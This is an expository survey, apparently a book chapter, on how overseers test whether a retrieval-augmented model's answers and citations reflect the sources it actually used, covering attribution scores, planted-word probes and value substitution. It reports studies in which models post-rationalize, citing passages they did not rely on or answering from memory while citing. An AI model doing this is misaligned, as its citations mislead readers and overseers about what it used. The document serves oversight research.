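An overseer with access to a model's internals can estimate how much each passage influenced an answer without removing passages one by one. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents MIRAGE, a method that does this in two steps.

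The first step finds the words in the answer that depend on the context. For each token, it compares the model's predictions when given the whole context with its predictions when given none, and flags the tokens where they differ most. In "The Veldan Bridge opened in 1931", it would probably flag "1931" but not "Bridge".

The second step traces each flagged token back to the context. Suppose the model wrote "1931" but would have written "1930" without the context. MIRAGE takes the difference between the probabilities of "1931" and "1930", and uses gradients to calculate how sensitive this difference is to a tiny change in each context token. It then cites the passages that contain the most influential tokens.

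MIRAGE agreed with human judgements 83.4% of the time on 1,144 short answers in five languages, or 86.7% after Qi and colleagues tuned its threshold on 142 labelled examples. A separate 11-billion-parameter model that checks whether one text implies another scored 84.2% using machine translation. But the human labels recorded which documents supported each answer, so these figures don't show whether MIRAGE finds the documents that influenced the answer.

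In one of Qi and colleagues' examples, someone asked how a library bar code can set off a security alarm. One retrieved document was about home security systems, and explained that entering a code on the keypad stops the siren. The model wrote that entering the code *prevents* false alarms. The model cited that document for the sentence, and the checker also matched the sentence to it, but MIRAGE didn't attribute the sentence to any document. Qi and colleagues count this as a success for MIRAGE, since the document doesn't support the claim. But the model may well have got the keypad from that document and misread it. If so, a measure of influence should have identified the document. Removing the document and scoring the sentence again would have been a more direct test.

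The method needs two forward passes and a backward pass for each flagged token, so it takes a lot of compute on long contexts or large models. Qi and colleagues tested it only on models with up to 7 billion parameters.

### How removal can mislead

Suppose the search also returned a newspaper article giving 1931 as the year the Veldan Bridge opened. The model can now answer from either source if the other is removed. If removing either one lowers the probability of "1931" from 0.90 to 0.88, each gets a leave-one-out score of 0.02, as if neither mattered. Removing both lowers the probability to 0.30, which gives a score of 1.10.

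ContextCite handles this somewhat better, because some of its masks remove both sources. A linear model fitted to all four cases (ignoring LASSO's penalty) gives each source a weight of 1.52, so they share the credit. But it predicts the probabilities badly:

| Sources kept | Probability of "1931" | Linear model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Either one | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Neither | 0.30 | 0.45 |

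Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest checking for errors like these on a few held-back masks before trusting the fitted model's weights. More copies of the same fact make the problem harder to detect. If five passages give the same date, only one random mask in 32 will remove them all, on average.

Repetition also distorts SelfCite's reward. If the answer has a probability of 0.85 given only the county history, citing that source alone now earns log 0.85 − log 0.88 = −0.03. The model would have to cite both sources to earn a good reward.

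In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how often long documents with charts and tables repeat facts. One report stated four times, twice in charts and twice in the text, what share of voters had seen more mudslinging than in past elections. In a sample from a standard benchmark, 19.5% of the questions required a fact that also appeared somewhere the annotators hadn't marked. For financial reports, about half of the questions did.

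The researchers then hid parts of the documents from four models. On questions with repeated facts, 41–56% of the correct answers held up when they hid only the marked location but not when they hid every known copy. GPT-6.1 Sol kept 94% of its correct answers in the first case and 53% in the second. Each model had only 25 to 32 such questions, so these figures are rough. The answers that held up in the second case may have come from copies nobody found, or from memory.

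Hiding every copy of a fact shows whether the answer depends on that fact, but not which copy the model read. Yuan and colleagues also found copies automatically, and hiding those closed 78% of the gap between hiding one location and hiding every known copy.

Low scores for every passage are therefore hard to interpret. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, remove one sentence at a time and measure how much the model's whole distribution over possible tokens shifts. If no removal shifts it by more than 0.02 bits, they suggest flagging the answer as "low-evidence", meaning that the model used its memory or the passages were irrelevant. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a similar rule, which assumes that the model already knew the content of any passage with a below-average share of the total score. Two passages that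 repeat each other could trigger either rule.

Scores can also miss a source when the model has already restated it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that reads a person's year of birth and writes: "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The scores may trace the first sentence to the context but show no source for the second, because the model can work out the age from the sentence it has just written. The overseer has to trace the second sentence back through the first by hand, or score the two together. The same problem is likely when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, since the reasoning may already contain every fact the answer needs.

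Removing a sentence can also change what the remaining ones mean. Another of their examples uses the context "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "he" refers to John. If the question is whether John visits San Francisco, the deletion adds a false claim to the context, and the score will measure the effect of that claim as well as the loss of the sentence.

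### Choosing what to remove

The right test depends on what the overseer wants to know:

| Question | What to remove | Extra runs |
|---|---|---|
| Did the retrieved text matter at all? | All of it | 1 |
| Did the answer need this passage? | The passage | 1 |
| Was this passage enough by itself? | Everything else | 1 |
| Did the answer depend on this fact? | Every passage that states it | 1, plus a search for copies |
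| Which sentences mattered most, including any planted ones? | Random halves of the context | About 32, plus a few to check the fit |

Removing whole paragraphs avoids most of the trouble with pronouns, and also removes copies of the same information within a paragraph. Removing sentences shows more precisely which text an answer depends on. Words can also be removed individually, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a linear model predicted the effects less well, probably because an answer depends on more words than sentences, and words depend more on each other.

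The overseer also has to decide what, if anything, to put in place of the removed passage. Deleting the passage is simplest, while a placeholder keeps the surrounding structure but may be unusual input for the model. If the two methods give very different scores, part of the effect probably comes from the edit itself.

For a large batch of answers, it makes sense to screen them with a small proxy model and rerun the surprising ones on the full model. ContextCite also uses less compute per statement on long answers, because the same 32 runs score every statement.

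Most of these methods need the probability that the model gives to a fixed piece of text, which an outside auditor may not be able to get. The auditor can still delete a passage, ask the question again and compare the answers. They should run each version of the prompt several times, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

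## Checking whether a citation names the source that was used

A model writes its citations in the same way as the rest of its answer, and nothing forces it to cite the passage it used. So even when it cites a passage for every statement, an overseer may still need to remove passages to find out which ones it used.

### What makes a citation faithful

Wallat and colleagues define a faithful citation as one that names a retrieved document that both supports the statement and causally affected it. *Citation correctness* requires only that the document support the statement, and most evaluations test only that.

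Wallat and colleagues use the term *post-rationalization* for when a model settles on an answer first and then attaches a citation that seems to fit. In their example about the capital of Germany, a second document says that Berlin has the best night-life. A model that already knew the capital may look for a document that agrees and cite the right one, which makes the citation correct but not faithful. If it looks only for the word "Berlin", it might cite the night-life document, and the citation would be neither correct nor faithful.

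The definition also rules out one kind of honest citation. Suppose a model misreads the ferry sentence in the Veldan Bridge example and cites passage B for the bridge's opening date. It has named the passage it used, but passage B doesn't support the claim, so the citation isn't faithful. An overseer should still prefer it to a citation of passage A, because anyone who opens passage B will see the mistake.

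Some systems write the whole answer and only then search for documents to cite. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with citing during writing and found a trade-off between coverage and correctness. But adding citations afterwards can't ensure faithfulness, meaning that the citation names the source the model used. A document found after the model has written "1931" did not cause the model to write it. If the model had also read some passages before answering, the later search might return one that it used, but only by luck, because the search uses only the finished text and has no record of how the model produced it.

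When a model writes its citations as it answers, they could be faithful, so it makes sense to test them.

### Planting words in another passage

If a citation is faithful, adding irrelevant text to some other passage shouldn't change it, as long as the answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues turned this into a test, often called the planting probe:

1. The model answers a question from retrieved passages and cites them.
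2. The researcher copies a few words from one of the model's cited statements and adds them to the end of a passage that the model didn't cite for it.
3. The model answers the same question again, with the altered passage in its context.
4. The researcher checks whether the model now cites the altered passage for that statement.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about Ledger that names the role and the film. Passage 4, a plot summary of an episode of a Batman television series, mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. Khan and Bhuyan added four words from the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of passage 4 and asked again. The model gave the same answer but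 cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still in its context.

Wallat and colleagues ran the first version of the test on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents. They compressed it to run on a single graphics processor and gave it questions from Natural Questions, each with five short passages from Wikipedia. The planted text was usually two to four tokens long. How often it attracted a citation depended on where they put it:

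| Passage that received the words | Cited for the planted statement |
|---|---|
| Random passage | 12% |
| Passage the model judged relevant but didn't cite | 57% |
| Passage the model cited for something else | 55% |

Wallat and colleagues report post-rationalization in up to 57% of citations. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) applies the figure to "current attributed RAG systems" in general.

The experiment supports a narrower claim. The 57% is the share of altered passages that one model cited, on one set of questions and with the kind of passage where planting worked best. It leaves out the 30–37% of reruns in which the model didn't repeat the original statement. It also seems to include cases where the model kept its original citation and added a second one to the altered passage. Passages in ordinary use don't usually end with part of the model's own answer.

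The low rate for random passages also shows that the topic had some effect on which passages Command R+ cited. A model that only matched words would cite a random passage with the planted words about as often as a relevant one. Cohere's prompt may have helped, because it has the model list the relevant documents and choose which to cite before it writes the answer.

### Subtracting the citations that would have happened anyway

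A model might cite an altered passage for reasons that have nothing to do with the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore ran the same context without the words and subtracted:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | words not planted)

They also made the test more mechanical. The prompt required exactly one citation at the end of every sentence, and they discarded answers that broke this rule. From each cited sentence they took the four consecutive words with the most letters. Since the model might word its second answer differently, they found the new sentence that shared the most words with the original and checked only that sentence's citation.

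Unlike Wallat and colleagues, they counted every rerun, whether or not the planted words reappeared in the answer. Those four words reappeared in 60–74% of answers even when nothing was planted, because the model had written them the first time, so their reappearance is weak evidence that planting them had an effect.

In the main version of the test, the words went into a passage that the model hadn't cited. Here the control rate is zero by construction. The model always chose its most probable next token, so the same prompt always gave the same answer. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt, and therefore the original answer, which didn't cite that passage. The planting accounts for the whole of each rate:

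| Questions | Source of passages | Citations that moved | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 52 of 371 | 14.0% | 10.4–17.8% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 29 of 319 | 9.1% | 6.2–12.0% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 64 of 433 | 14.8% | 11.8–18.2% |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 25 of 864 | 2.9% | 1.8–3.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan put the rate of moved citations in the Wikipedia results at roughly one in seven. Over all three sets, it is closer to one in eight. They don't know why the rate was so much lower on RAGTruth, which has longer answers and a different kind of passage, and they warn against treating a rate from one set of questions as a property of the model. Some of the moved citations may be fairly harmless. For 37% of the Natural Questions items, all five passages came from a single document, so a reader who followed the wrong citation would still reach the right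 article.

These rates are far below 57%, and the way Wallat and colleagues chose which reruns to count doesn't explain the gap. If every rerun they left out had counted as an unchanged citation, their figure would still be 36–40%. The two studies also used different models, prompts, planted words and citation rules, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

Another version of the test shows how badly a missing control can mislead. Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence, then checked whether the new answer cited that passage anywhere. It did so 79–90% of the time, which looks like proof that the model will cite almost anything. Without the planted words, the figure was 100%, because they had selected these passages for having a citation. The planting had actually *lowered* the rate by 10 to 21 points. When they looked only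 at the sentence the words came from, 11–20% of the citations moved. (Wallat and colleagues' 55% comes from the same kind of passage, but they describe counting citations for the planted statement in particular, so it needn't have this flaw.)

A third version replaced an uncited passage with one from an unrelated question and planted the words there. Because this changes the passage as well as the words, it required separate control runs with the unrelated passage but without the words. Across all the models in the study, the unrelated passage was cited in only 17 of 7,625 control runs. With the words added, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cited it in 2% to 11% of runs, depending on the questions.

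The control matters even more for a model whose answers vary from run to run. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) recorded searches by an agent built on GPT-5.4 and had the model write its final answers again from the same material. Whether an answer cited a given document changed 15% of the time, which is about the same as the highest rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the main version of the test, 14.8%. For a model that varies this much, an overseer needs several runs with the planted words and several without.

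### Agents trained to answer correctly

Developers now train search agents with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to do more of whatever earns a reward. Usually the reward depends on whether the final answer matches a reference answer. An agent might learn to cite more carefully as a side effect of learning to use its sources well.

Khan and Bhuyan tested three such agents, all trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so that any difference from the base model had to come from the extra training. These are the shares of citations that followed the planted words:

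| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents was detectably more faithful than the base model. Eleven of the twelve differences could easily be noise. The exception was R-Search on RAGTruth, which was 3.0 points worse (95% interval 1.2 to 4.8). That difference was no longer significant when Khan and Bhuyan used unrelated passages or counted citations anywhere in the answer.

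The result isn't very surprising. An agent that finds the right answer but cites the wrong passage still gets the full reward, so training does nothing to correct how it cites.

The study's samples gave it an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller improvement. On Natural Questions and HAGRID, an agent would have had to cut its rate roughly in half to improve by 7 points. For Search-R1 on Natural Questions, the 95% interval for the change runs from 6.9 points better to 4.2 points worse, so a large improvement is unlikely but a modest one is quite possible. On RAGTruth, a 7-point improvement was impossible because the base rate was only 2.9%, although the larger sample gave tighter intervals.

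The test conditions were also unfamiliar to the agents. They had learned to search over several turns, but Khan and Bhuyan turned off search and gave every model the same five passages. This kept the evidence equal but may have changed how the agents behaved. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, against 37% for the base model, so its remaining answers may not be typical. The study also can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of extra training in general, because it didn't include a model trained on the same data by another method.

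Khan and Bhuyan suggest using the test in training, by penalising an agent whenever its citation follows planted words. This would take little compute and wouldn't need a second model as judge. But they always put the words at the end of a passage, and an agent could learn to ignore stray words there without citing more honestly elsewhere. As with rewards based on removing passages, a different test would have to confirm any improvement.

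Rewarding good reasoning might not fix the citations either. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) extends Search-R1's training to also reward reasoning that fits the retrieved information and answers that fit the reasoning. An agent could meet both criteria using passage 1 and still cite passage 4.

### How one model decides to cite

Planting shows that a citation can move but doesn't identify what inside the model moved it. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for the mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run into another.

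Their prompts contained one short document and one question. In the relevant version, the document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and the question asked for Uganda's capital. In the irrelevant version, the document was an unrelated fact with the same structure. The instructions were to cite the document if it was relevant, and otherwise to answer from memory without a citation. Once the model has written "Kampala", it must either open a bracket to start a citation or end the sentence with a full stop. van Dort and Heuss measured the gap between its raw scores for these two tokens, and calculated how much of the difference between the two runs each copied state accounted for:

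score = (gap after patching − gap with irrelevant document) / (gap with relevant document − gap with irrelevant document)

A score of 1 means that copying one state from the relevant run fully restored the preference for citing, and a score of 0 means it had no effect.

No single component controlled the decision. The process seems to start when the first MLP layer processes the name "Uganda" in the document. Information from there reaches the word "Uganda" in the question. Although the question is identical in both runs, swapping the internal state at that one word between them was enough to restore or break the citation. Van Dort and Heuss think this state roughly indicates that the document mentions the same entity.

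Many components in the middle layers then contribute to the preference for citing. Corrupting one attention head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of this preference, but restoring any single component usually recovered only 10–30%. This would be expected if the model cites only when several conditions all hold. Finally, components in later layers shift the output towards the bracket and away from the full stop.

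The internal state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences on the decision to cite. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that this decision may be computed in parallel with the answer rather than from it. If so, the model could take "Kampala" from the document or from memory and add the same citation either way, because the document and the question both mention Uganda.

The evidence for name matching is stronger than the evidence for two separate processes. Van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so they couldn't check whether the computations for answering and citing overlap. They found a cluster of effects at the answer token in the later layers and treat a correct answer token as one of the conditions for citing. This suggests at least some connection between the two computations.

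Even the name matching depends on the choice of prompts. The irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so the name alone was enough to tell the two versions apart. A harder test would use a document saying that Uganda borders Kenya, which a model would cite for the answer "Kampala" only if it matched names without checking the fact.

van Dort and Heuss then changed the model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening the components they had found. Multiplying their outputs by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers. Multiplying a stricter selection by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. They also tried the components on 6,808 of HotpotQA's multi-document questions. The share of answers that cited exactly the right documents rose from 0.1% to 2.4%, a large relative gain that still leaves nearly all of them wrong.

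These results confirm that the components affect citing. But when van Dort and Heuss strengthened them across the full set of single-document questions, the model produced more correct citations and slightly more unwanted ones. The components seem to control how readily the model cites, and adjusting them doesn't make a citation match the source of the answer. Nearly all the analysis also uses one fairly small model and very short prompts, so it may not apply to an agent with dozens of web pages in its context.

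In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) studied citations in longer reports. They gave two Llama models up to 15 documents per report and recorded the models' internal activity as they wrote each citation number. The MLP layers, which the researchers treat as the route for stored knowledge, contributed more to correct citations than to incorrect ones. This complicates the idea that bad citations come from too much reliance on memory. The researchers suggest that a model's memory helps it confirm what it reads.

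There is another explanation, because their labels record only whether the cited document supports the claim. A model that remembers a fact and then picks a document that agrees would also show strong recall alongside a correct citation. Their best detector of incorrect citations reached an AUROC of 0.737, and on the larger model about two-thirds of its warnings were false alarms. (Dassen and colleagues also planted a false citation of their own, to Shakespeare, in the paper's introduction, to show how readily even experts trust a reference.)

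### What a moved citation proves

At least three explanations fit the Heath Ledger example. The model may have known that Ledger played the Joker and then looked for a passage with matching words. It may have read the answer in passage 1 and chosen the citation separately, again by matching words. Or it may have followed its instructions rather literally. The prompt limited it to the numbered passages, and passage 4, which was already about Batman and the Joker, now contained "Heath Ledger plays the".

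The answer comes from memory only in the first story, and the planting test can't show which story is true. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge the literal reading and say they haven't checked by hand how often it applies. One way to find out would be to plant the same four words in scrambled order. If "plays the Ledger Heath" attracted just as many citations, it would be hard to argue that the model was citing passage 4 for its meaning.

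In all three stories, however, a few words were enough to change which passage the model named, even though the original source stayed in place. This is a good reason not to treat the citation as a record of what the model used, even if the model got its answer from one of the passages.

A document's formatting can also affect how often a model cites it. Selvam and Ghosh took 113 pairs of web documents in which both documents supported the same fact, and rewrote one of each pair either as plain prose or with headings and lists. The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer on average, while the total number of citations didn't rise. In one pair, about a rule that passports must be valid for six months, the rewritten page received no citations as prose and three or four when structured. A model might make more use of a well-organised page, so this doesn't prove that the citations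 are unfaithful. Selvam and Ghosh say that they measured visible credit and not reliance.

A citation that doesn't move doesn't prove much either, because a model could answer from memory and still pass the planting test every time by choosing its citations by meaning instead of wording. Abbas and colleagues tested for memory more directly by changing the fact in the passages and checking whether the answer changed to match. By that measure, 8.2% of the checkable claims from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the base model in Khan and Bhuyan's study, came from memory. All 35 of those claims had a citation, and software that checks whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at finding them. The two studies used different questions, so we can't tell whether the claims that came from memory are also the ones whose citations would move.

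Tests that remove the cited source give a more favourable picture of citations. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz, 2026) studied agents that answer questions by exploring a knowledge graph, a network of entities and the relations between them. It used 25 questions that the underlying model couldn't answer alone. When an agent tried again without the entities it had cited, accuracy fell from 76% to 36%. When the same number of randomly chosen uncited entities were deleted instead, accuracy was 84%. So when the model couldn't answer from memory, the citations mostly named evidence that the agent needed.

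The agent's citations didn't name everything it used. It visited about twelve entities per question and cited about two. When only the cited entities were left in the graph, its accuracy was 68%. Another version of the agent, which had to submit its evidence for checking before it could answer, fell from 80% to 28% in the same test. Some of that drop may have come from the agent losing its route through the graph, since accuracy was 60% when the uncited entities stayed in place with their text hidden. The test had only 25 questions, so each answer changes accuracy by 4 percentage points and the smaller differences mean little.

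An overseer who finds that a citation has moved can follow up in the same way. In the Ledger example, they would undo the planting, remove passage 1 and ask again. If the model replies that it doesn't know, it probably took its earlier answer from passage 1 and cited the wrong passage. If it still answers Heath Ledger, the answer may have come from its training or from another passage.

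## Telling whether an answer was read or remembered

Removing a passage shows what a model can do without it, but doesn't show how the model used the passage when it was there. A model that still answers "Heath Ledger" without the passage may have read the name in it earlier, when the passage was present.

When the passage and the model's memory agree, you can't tell from the answer which one the model used. They usually do agree, because search systems often return pages that the model also saw in training. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) names this problem in its title. Researchers usually get around it by making the passage and the memory disagree.

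### Changing the fact in the passage

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, did this by editing the passage. One of their questions asks who the US fought in the First World War, and the passage mentions a declaration of war on Germany. They changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" and asked again. A model that relies on the passage should now answer Taiwan, and one that still answers Germany is probably remembering. This is *value substitution*:

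1. Take questions whose answer is a name, date or number, and keep the ones that the model gets right with the original passage.
2. Replace the answer everywhere in the passage with another of the same type, such as one place with another.
3. Ask again, and record whether the model gives the original answer, the substitute or something else.

The result is usually a single figure:

memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

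In one test on Natural Questions, the model gave the original answer 17% of the time and the substitute 47% of the time, for a ratio of 27%. The remaining 36% of its answers matched neither, and the ratio ignores them. When an edited passage claimed that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", for example, the model answered "the oiled bird". (It means "the crazy chicken".)

Longpre and colleagues found that larger models relied more on memory. On questions with familiar answers, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. But these models had learned to answer from a single retrieved passage that often lacked the answer, so they did better by relying on memory.

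Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, tested a model trained with 100 passages per question. When they changed the answer in every passage, its ratio was 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on a set of trivia questions. On Natural Questions, the ratio was 1.5% when the model received one passage, so the training seems to matter more than the length of the prompt. Longpre and colleagues also cut one model's ratio from 27.1% to 1.9% by adding edited passages to its training data. A model's reliance on memory therefore depends partly on how developers train it.

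A low ratio can mean either that a model favors the passage or that it never learned the original answer. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) notes that the ratio can't separate these cases. Asking each question without a passage helps tell them apart. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) did this with 2,146 prompts per model and found that small models could produce almost none of the facts in some categories, such as who wrote a book. They still ranked the right name above a random wrong one at least half the time, but guessing would do about as well.

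### How many cited claims come from memory

Abbas and colleagues applied value substitution to answers with citations. They gave six models 800 factual questions each, with five retrieved passages per question. When a number, usually a year, appeared in both the answer and the passages, they changed it throughout the passages and asked again. They excluded cases where the number also appeared in the question, and discarded new answers that contained both the original and replacement numbers or neither.

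When asked who played Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*, the model dated the film to 1977 and cited three of the passages that had been edited to date it to 1952, so the year counted as coming from memory. When asked for the first iPhone's release date, the model answered 1967, which is obviously wrong but came from the edited passages.

| Model | Claims from memory | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
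| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 0.6–2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 4.5–9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 6.1–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 6.0–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 10.4–16.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 12.6–19.4% |

Within the Qwen family, the rate rose with model size, although the differences among the three largest models could be noise. Model family mattered at least as much. Llama's rate was almost double that of the Qwen model closest in size.

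These rates also depend on how far the edit moved the date. The default was 18 to 40 years. With a change of only 2 to 5 years, the rate fell to 4.6% for the 7B Qwen model and 8.5% for the 14B model. With a change of 120 to 200 years, it rose to 16.3% and 17.6%. A model is right to refuse to date the iPhone to the 1800s, and Abbas and colleagues accept that their test partly measures resistance to implausible evidence. Because the smallest edits are the most plausible, they come closest to testing what an overseer cares about.

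The prompt also affected the rate. The 7B model's rate was 5.4% with no worked examples of cited answers and 12.6% with four, so comparing two models this way requires using the same prompt for both.

#### Clues left in the passages

An early version of the experiment gave much higher rates because it changed the passages but not their titles. If the year in the text of a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" is changed to 2029, a model can still read 2016 in the title, and the test will wrongly count this as memory. Human judges disagreed with 18 of the first 97 labels, 15 of them because of the titles. Correcting the mistake lowered the 7B model's rate from 18.7% to 8.2% and Llama's from 22.3% to 15.7%.

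Other clues could cause the same error. In the Veldan Bridge example, changing 1931 to 1947 would not be enough if the passage also placed the opening two years after the Wall Street Crash. An overseer should check some edited passages by hand for remaining clues to the original answer.

#### When the model notices the edit

In 140 cases, about a quarter of its records, the 14B model gave the edited value and then questioned it. For example, when asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the edited year, 2029, and added that the dates seemed unusually high and could be an error. Llama did this 5 times and the 7B model once.

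An overseer would probably want a model to object when it follows a passage it disagrees with, but such answers are hard to classify. Abbas and colleagues count them as coming from the context because they give the edited value. Leaving them out would raise the 14B model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. Three people labelled 120 of this model's answers, and their majority verdict disagreed with the automatic label on 20. In 15 of those 20, the model had followed the passage while objecting to it, and the judges counted the answer as memory.

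It also complicates tests of stronger models, because a model that detects an edited passage may respond to it differently than to an ordinary one, and then the result won't apply to ordinary answers. Smaller edits reduce the problem but don't remove it. The 14B model still produced 43 objections when the dates moved by only 2 to 5 years.

#### Citations give no warning

The four models with at least 3 billion parameters attached a citation to 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, about the same share as for claims from the passages. Readers therefore can't identify the remembered claims by looking for missing citations.

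Automatic support checkers did no better. Abbas and colleagues tested four programs that judge whether one text implies another, and the programs had an average AUROC of 0.53. They attribute this to post-rationalization, which leaves the checker with a passage that agrees with the claim.

This account describes ordinary use well, but it doesn't fit the experiment very well. The edit had removed the original number from every passage, so none of the passages the 7B model cited for its 35 remembered claims contained the number it gave. A careful reader could have noticed this, but the checkers seem to have missed a wrong year in a passage about the right subject, which is a weakness in their checking.

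### Looking for memory without editing anything

Value substitution needs a fact that software can find and replace. About 70% of the answers in the main experiment had a suitable number, but in two other sets of questions only 16.5% and 21.8% did. It also requires the model to write a second answer. A score that worked on the original answer would be more convenient, so Abbas and colleagues tested ten candidates against their labels:

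| What the method measures | Number of methods | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| How the passages change the model's prediction of the disputed number | 2 | 0.79 |
| How the passages change the probability of the whole sentence | 2 | 0.67–0.70 |
| How much individual passages contribute | 4 | 0.59–0.67 |
| Whether the passages support or favour the claim | 2 | 0.46–0.51 |

The best methods compare the model's predictions with and without the passages at the point where it is about to write the number. Suppose a model gives "1931" a probability of 0.90 with the passages and 0.85 without them. The passages made little difference, so the model may have remembered the year. If the probability without them is 0.05, the model probably needed to read them.

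Scoring the whole sentence works less well because only one of its dozen or so tokens contains the disputed number, and the others dilute the signal. The usual weakness of removing individual passages is that another passage or the model's memory can supply the same number. ContextCite, which removes random halves of the context, scored 0.507 on the 7B model, about the same as guessing.

An AUROC of 0.79 also somewhat overstates how well the detector would work in real use, because the experiment specifies which number to examine. A real detector would have to examine every number in the answer and pick the most suspicious. Doing this on the 7B model lowered the AUROC from 0.760 to 0.668.

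### What a model knows and what it uses

The best detectors depended on running the model without the passages to see whether it could produce the number alone. Once the passages were in the prompt, the model's confidence in the number was almost useless for telling where the number came from, because confidence is high both for a year the model has just read and for one it remembers.

That isn't the same as whether it did. Abbas and colleagues divided the 7B model's claims according to whether it could give the original value with no passages:

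| | Followed the edited passage | Repeated the original value |
|---|---|---|
| Could give the value unaided | 191 | 29 |
| Could not | 199 | 6 |

The model was more than four times as likely to repeat the original value if it knew that value beforehand. But it followed the edited passage in 191 of the 220 cases where it knew the original. Flagging every claim where the model knew the original value would therefore catch 29 of the 35 remembered claims but raise 191 false alarms. The detector's AUROC fell to 0.651 when the researchers tested it only on claims the model knew, where an overseer most needs help.

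Even value substitution shows only which source the model follows when the passage and the model's memory disagree. When they agree, the model could be using both. A model that answers from the passage when they conflict probably also reads it when they agree, but this is an inference.

Whether a model answers from the passage or from memory can also depend on how the passage is worded. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, gave models false statements about the colours of things, such as that grass is purple. Qwen2.5-7B followed the context 90% of the time when the prompt presented the claim as definite, and 14% when it presented the same claim as an unverified rumour. The model's knowledge of grass was the same in both cases. Value substitution could therefore give different results if a county history's wording were that the bridge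 "is thought to have opened in 1931" rather than "opened in 1931".

#### Putting the knowledge into the weights

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* examines the same problem by controlling what the model knows. The researchers trained three models further on a collection of cybersecurity documents. This raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on related multiple-choice questions, asked without any context, from 42.2% to 76.6%, so the model had learned from the documents.

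They then gave the original and retrained models the same contexts. Each context had six segments, three from the training documents and three from other documents. Four attribution methods ranked the segments by influence, and the researchers measured how closely the rankings from before and after retraining agreed, giving most weight to the top places. Identical rankings would score 1, and two random rankings would score about 0.3.

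| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Learning the material reshuffled the rankings a great deal. (Retraining on unrelated text might also move them somewhat, so a control of that kind would help to show how much of the change came from the new knowledge.)

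The researchers regard the shift as a failure, because a segment that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned the same fact. Their example is a documentation page stating that a certain command works in version 1 of pandas, a data-analysis tool. If the model already knows this, the page may get a score near zero. That score is wrong as a measure of support, but it may be right as a measure of influence, since removing the page wouldn't change the answer. An overseer could take the low score to mean that the page is irrelevant and discard good evidence.

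The researchers also adapted each method to label segments as either already in the weights or new to the model. The best method labeled 52% correctly, against 50% for guessing. The correct labels recorded only whether a segment came from the training documents, and the test used only questions that the retrained model could answer with no context. So even a perfect score would have shown only that a method could detect what the model had seen before, not which segments it had used.

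#### Signals from inside the model

Most of these methods use only the model's output probabilities. Yu and colleagues looked at its internal states instead, with a method they call *computational reality monitoring*. The name comes from psychology, where reality monitoring is how people tell what they perceived from what they imagined.

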